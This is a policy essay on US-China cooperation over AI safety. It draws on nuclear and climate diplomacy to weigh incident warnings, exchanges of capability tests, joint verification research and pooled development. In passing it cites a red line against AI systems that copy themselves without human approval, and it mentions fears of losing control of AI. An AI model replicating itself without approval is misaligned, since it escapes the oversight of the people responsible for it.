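Some differences between nuclear technology and AI favour cooperation. Zaidi and Dafoe pointed out in 2021 that AI research is more public and international than nuclear research was, and that the great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in the 1940s. They also judged relations to be less zero-sum. Since then, however, the leading laboratories have become more secretive and the rivalry has sharpened. Other differences make cooperation harder. The world saw what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, but warnings about AI accidents can sound theoretical or far-fetched. The break-ins of July 2026 gave politicians a real example, though a mild one. A complex system that adapts is also probably harder to make safe than a bomb.

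The nuclear comparison may also suggest the wrong kind of agreement. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people, would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive abilities into more hands. If it threatens the nuclear balance, Washington and Beijing could settle much of the problem between themselves, as Washington and Moscow did in SALT. If it spreads destructive abilities, biological weapons are the closer comparison, and an agreement between the two governments would leave out many of the people who have those abilities. Anyone can download open-weight models, so the second possibility is already at least partly true.

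Pooled development also has a nuclear precedent, which failed. In the Baruch Plan of June 1946, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed an international authority to own or manage dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced so many obstacles, including mistrust that had grown since early 1945 and conflicting interests around the world, that it would probably have failed even if some of them had been removed. By the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up hope of international control, although negotiations continued until the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe also find that radical schemes can win broad support, even from sceptics, but that some of this support is cynical and it can fade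 quickly. A politician's public support for an ambitious AI agreement is therefore weak evidence that he would accept one.

A more general problem with learning from famous successes is that a method common among them may be just as common among failures. Suppose that eight of ten well-known agreements began with small steps, but so did 32 of 40 forgotten attempts that failed. Small-step attempts then succeeded 8 times out of 40 and the others 2 times out of 10, which is 20% in both cases. Nobody has a complete list of failed attempts, since many ended in private conversations. The cases are also not independent, because the same two superpowers and often the same officials took part in most of them.

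Zaidi and Dafoe have only one historical episode to work with, so they suggest studying how decisions were made along the way instead of relying on the outcome. We can use the nuclear cases in the same way, to learn how a tactic works but not how often it succeeds. Robert Byrd needed something to tell voters in West Virginia, and Soviet officials feared spying at their test site. Legislators and security services in 2026 have similar worries, even though the technology is different.

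Climate diplomacy is a closer comparison in some ways, because China was the partner and the private sector owned much of the technology. Li argues that US-China climate cooperation depended on support from top leaders and shrank sharply when Trump withdrew that support in his first term. The AI talks have the same weakness. The Straits Times quoted Trump, who leaves office in January 2029, telling Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

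### Four proposals and five tactics

The table sets four proposals, in rising order of ambition, against the five tactics.

| Proposal | Safety-only framing | Reciprocal and reversible steps | Verification first | Support in both parties | Acting after a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Helps, because it is accurate | Helps, because each warning is separate | Does not apply, and would cause delay | Useful for funding and a reporting law | Helps, if a draft is ready |
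| Exchange of tests for dangerous capabilities | Helps for general methods, fails for detailed tests | Reciprocal, but not reversible | Can check that the rival tests, not how it uses what it learns | Necessary, because opponents can call it a gift | Creates demand for the most sensitive tests |
| Joint research on verification | Helps, because spillover is low | Helps, because work divides into experiments | Does not apply, since the research makes later checks possible | Helps, because senators already ask for verification | Weak, because results come slowly |
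| Pooled development of a frontier system | Fails, because the aim is a more powerful system | Fails, because neither side can take know-how back | Essential, but adequate methods do not exist | Fails at present | Fails unless the fear is extreme and lasting |

The cells are judgements, and the two middle rows are the most open to dispute.

### Incident warnings

Warnings satisfy nearly all six conditions, but private ownership of the laboratories is a problem. Although the president can open a line to Beijing without a vote in Congress, laboratories would first need a duty to report accidents, which would probably take a law. The incident channel therefore depends more on Congress than the hotline did. A company that expected Washington to pass its report to Beijing would also want to reveal as little as possible, so the law would have to specify what officials may pass on.

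Secrecy makes it harder for senators to endorse cooperation. Beijing will send warnings that embarrass it only if it trusts Washington to keep them private, but senators can't vouch for messages they never see. Briefing a few senators in closed sessions and publishing a yearly count of the messages would satisfy both Beijing and the senators reasonably well.

The two governments also have to decide how serious an incident must be before they use the line. A low threshold will mean frequent messages, which give opponents plenty to leak. If the threshold is high, the line may go unused for years, and its staff will lose their skills and perhaps their budget. The operators of the Moscow hotline avoid this by exchanging test messages every hour. AI officials could similarly practise with invented accidents, which would not reveal any company's secrets.

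### Exchange of tests for dangerous capabilities

"Testing" covers some subjects that are much more sensitive than others. In their Brookings article, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander would begin with three: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures, such as defective code or bad advice that could badly damage infrastructure. Reliability is the easiest to discuss but the least frightening, so a president who rushed into an exchange after a biological scare would be starting with one of the most sensitive subjects.

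Reciprocity is also difficult if each side must give the same thing, because American specialists have done more technical research on the safety of frontier models. Osgood's rule of letting the rival choose how it reciprocates would help. Sheehan thinks China could offer its experience of regulating AI, including compulsory registration and testing of models, standards that officials write with companies and academics, and labels on AI-generated content. He also thinks some future advances in testing may come from Chinese laboratories. But China's rules began as controls on online information, and he accepts that many of them contradict American values. Opponents in Congress could easily mock such a deal as trading American safety research for lessons from Chinese censors.

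Neither side is likely to see the other's best models. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets organisations use Mythos to repair their software, grew to 150 members in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. They quote Paul Triolo, the China technology specialist, calling Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive" in Washington. Specialists would therefore have to compare methods without trying them on each other's leading systems, which reduces both spillover and what either side can learn.

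Chinese developers publish so many models that a weak form of "verification first" is possible. Before describing an American method, officials could ask Chinese specialists to demonstrate how they test one of their own open-weight models. Beijing would not have to reveal a secret system, and a poor demonstration would be a good reason to go no further.

The choice of delegates could decide whether any of this happens. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Washington sent technical experts to Geneva in 2024 while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. This seems to conflict with Asia Society's view that generalist diplomats ran the American side of that channel, although a meeting and the routine work around it can have different staff. Both accounts support agreeing on each side's list of specialists before setting a date.

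### Joint research on verification

Research on how to check claims about AI fits the tactics almost as well as incident warnings do, but neither government has announced any such research. Bucknall and colleagues rated its risks low. The senators who wrote to Trump in September already want "technological verification", so a sponsor could present the research as a first step toward it. A joint trial would also be an inexpensive way to test Dodge and Hochberg's claim that meaningful verification is almost impossible.

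Private money can keep such research going when governments quarrel. Li describes a foundation-funded dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University that began in October 2019 and has held twelve rounds, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. Its main product is a glossary, last updated in January 2026, that sets out American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Leading scientists at a separate series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, agreed in Beijing in March 2024 on five technical red lines, including a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human approval.

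But Li also argues that this work rarely reaches policymakers. He writes that the glossary is more precise than anything the American government has produced, but that there is no process for adding its definitions to federal standards. Some Chinese research institutions belong to the state, so foreign colleagues wonder whether they are hearing a scientist's opinion or an official's. He suggests appointing people to bring results from the private dialogues to the two countries' standards bodies, and hiring more people who have taken part in the dialogues into government.

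The features that make this research politically survivable also make it less useful. Foundation money protects it from Congress, but a senator has little reason to trust an instrument that no American official has examined. The government could leave the early work to universities and have its own laboratories test the finished devices, which would involve officials only when there was something to check. The work will still be slow, so although a scare may bring in money, the instruments will not be ready until long after the public has lost interest.

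### Pooled development

None of the five tactics would work for pooled development of a frontier system under present conditions. Officials could not call it safety-only without misleading people, because its purpose is to build something powerful. Neither government could take back what its partner's engineers had learned. The checks needed to show that nobody was running a better secret programme do not yet work. The project's American sponsor would also contradict the president, who wants to win the race and, according to Global Times, said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad.

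Hochberg, in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control*, says that a great power will need "independent, cutting-edge AI capabilities" for both economic and military reasons. A jointly owned system cannot be independent, so a senator who agrees with Hochberg has to reject joint ownership, whatever the safeguards.

The idea of pooling could return. The Baruch Plan sounded extreme and still became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. If both governments believed they were about to lose control of AI, they might consider pooling for the same reasons. Work on verification would then matter more than any draft treaty, because verification is the part that takes years.

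### Conflicts between the tactics

Several of these tactics work against each other, though politicians often talk as if they could use them all at once. Safety-only framing suits exchanges that involve no bargaining, while reciprocal steps require each side to give something for what it gets. Reversible steps reassure opponents now but make it easy for them to end the cooperation after the next election. Tighter chip controls could win votes for a deal in Congress but lose Beijing's support.

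The sharpest conflict is between moving quickly after a crisis and verifying before transfer. If a quarrel again has a 10% chance each month of ending the talks, a thin agreement that takes five months has a 59% chance of being signed, and a fully verified one that takes two years has about an 8% chance. Governments could try to get both by signing the thin agreement first, then spending another 19 months on the verified one.

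Whether this sequence works depends on how the first agreement affects the risk of quarrels and leaders' willingness to continue. If the quarrels are just as likely afterwards, the chance of reaching the verified agreement is still 8%. If the thin agreement calms relations enough to halve the monthly risk to 5%, the chance rises to about 22% (0.9⁵ × 0.95¹⁹). But leaders who have signed something may feel they have dealt with the problem. If they continue to the second stage only about a third of the time, the improvement disappears.

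| After the thin agreement | Chance of reaching the verified one |
|---|---|
| Monthly risk stays at 10%, talks continue | 8% |
| Monthly risk falls to 5%, talks continue | 22% |
| Monthly risk falls to 5%, leaders continue half the time | 11% |
| Monthly risk falls to 5%, leaders continue a quarter of the time | 6% |

So signing something quickly makes sense only if the text obliges somebody to continue the work. A date for the next meeting is a weak obligation, as the uncertainty over the November session shows. Named working groups with an annual budget would be stronger.

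### How much to aim for

Advocates of modest and ambitious aims also disagree here. Sheehan regards binding agreements as a bonus, because he thinks the most important decisions about AI safety will be made inside each country. He thinks dialogue still helps, since leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume that it has taken none. MacCarthy and Schonander go further and say the talks should not be a negotiation at all. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear launch decisions, which they say each side made because it already believed in the policy. The governments negotiated only when and how to announce it. VOA reported that Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University sees the realistic goal as a conversation about how each country views the risks and what it can do within its own system.

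This approach is easy to defend at home because it gives the rival nothing, but if both governments would have acted anyway, the talks change little beyond what each knows about the other. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposes building on the 2024 statement with an official dialogue on military AI, but warns that the two countries disagree about the role of the United Nations and the values that rules should express. Sheehan says that his approach "might well prove insufficient" and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. Governments have rarely done so in diplomacy without a draft text and trained staff, so even supporters of modest aims have a reason to fund verification research now.

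McGuire and Triolo would ask for more. McGuire wants agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyber operations, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both goals too ambitious for the next phase. McGuire also wants tighter export controls, and a senator who agreed with him on both points would be a much more persuasive endorser than one who had always favoured friendlier relations.

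The senators who want a formal agreement also have a good argument. Parallel action lasts only as long as each government finds it convenient, and a laboratory under commercial pressure will not slow down because officials have exchanged views. Their letter, in the Senate Commerce Committee's release, adds that any guardrails the two countries develop will serve as a standard for the rest of the world. But they also ask Trump to act without delay and to include technological verification, and an agreement to limit training could currently be quick or verified, but not both.

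Dodge and Hochberg oppose any agreement because China might cheat. That is a strong argument against a cap on training, a matched slowdown or pooled development, but a much weaker one against warnings, which leave the United States free to build whatever it likes. Hochberg does not dismiss the danger of AI itself, and writes that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own". He and Dodge could reply that even harmless talks give officials a reason to overlook bad behaviour, as may have happened with Megaspeed. Officials could reduce that risk by publishing, before the talks become routine, the kinds of conduct that would end them.

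The remaining critics favour cooperation but think that the politically survivable steps are too small to matter. An incident channel would have carried news of the Hugging Face break-in but would not have prevented it. After three summits in 2026, neither government has promised to delay any model. The critics are right about the direct effects, and a thin deal could do harm if it persuaded people that governments had the problem under control. Defenders have to show that small steps lead to larger ones, and the record so far is poor. The 2024 statement led to no further AI agreement between the two governments for about eighteen months. Its successor on military AI is broader but exists only in officials' spoken accounts.

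The coming weeks will provide some evidence. The trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027, The Straits Times reported, a week after the new Congress meets. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think that new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could all strain relations. So far the AI talks have taken place alongside trade talks and leaders' summits. A separate working meeting of AI specialists, especially during a trade quarrel, would be better evidence of progress than another summit promise.
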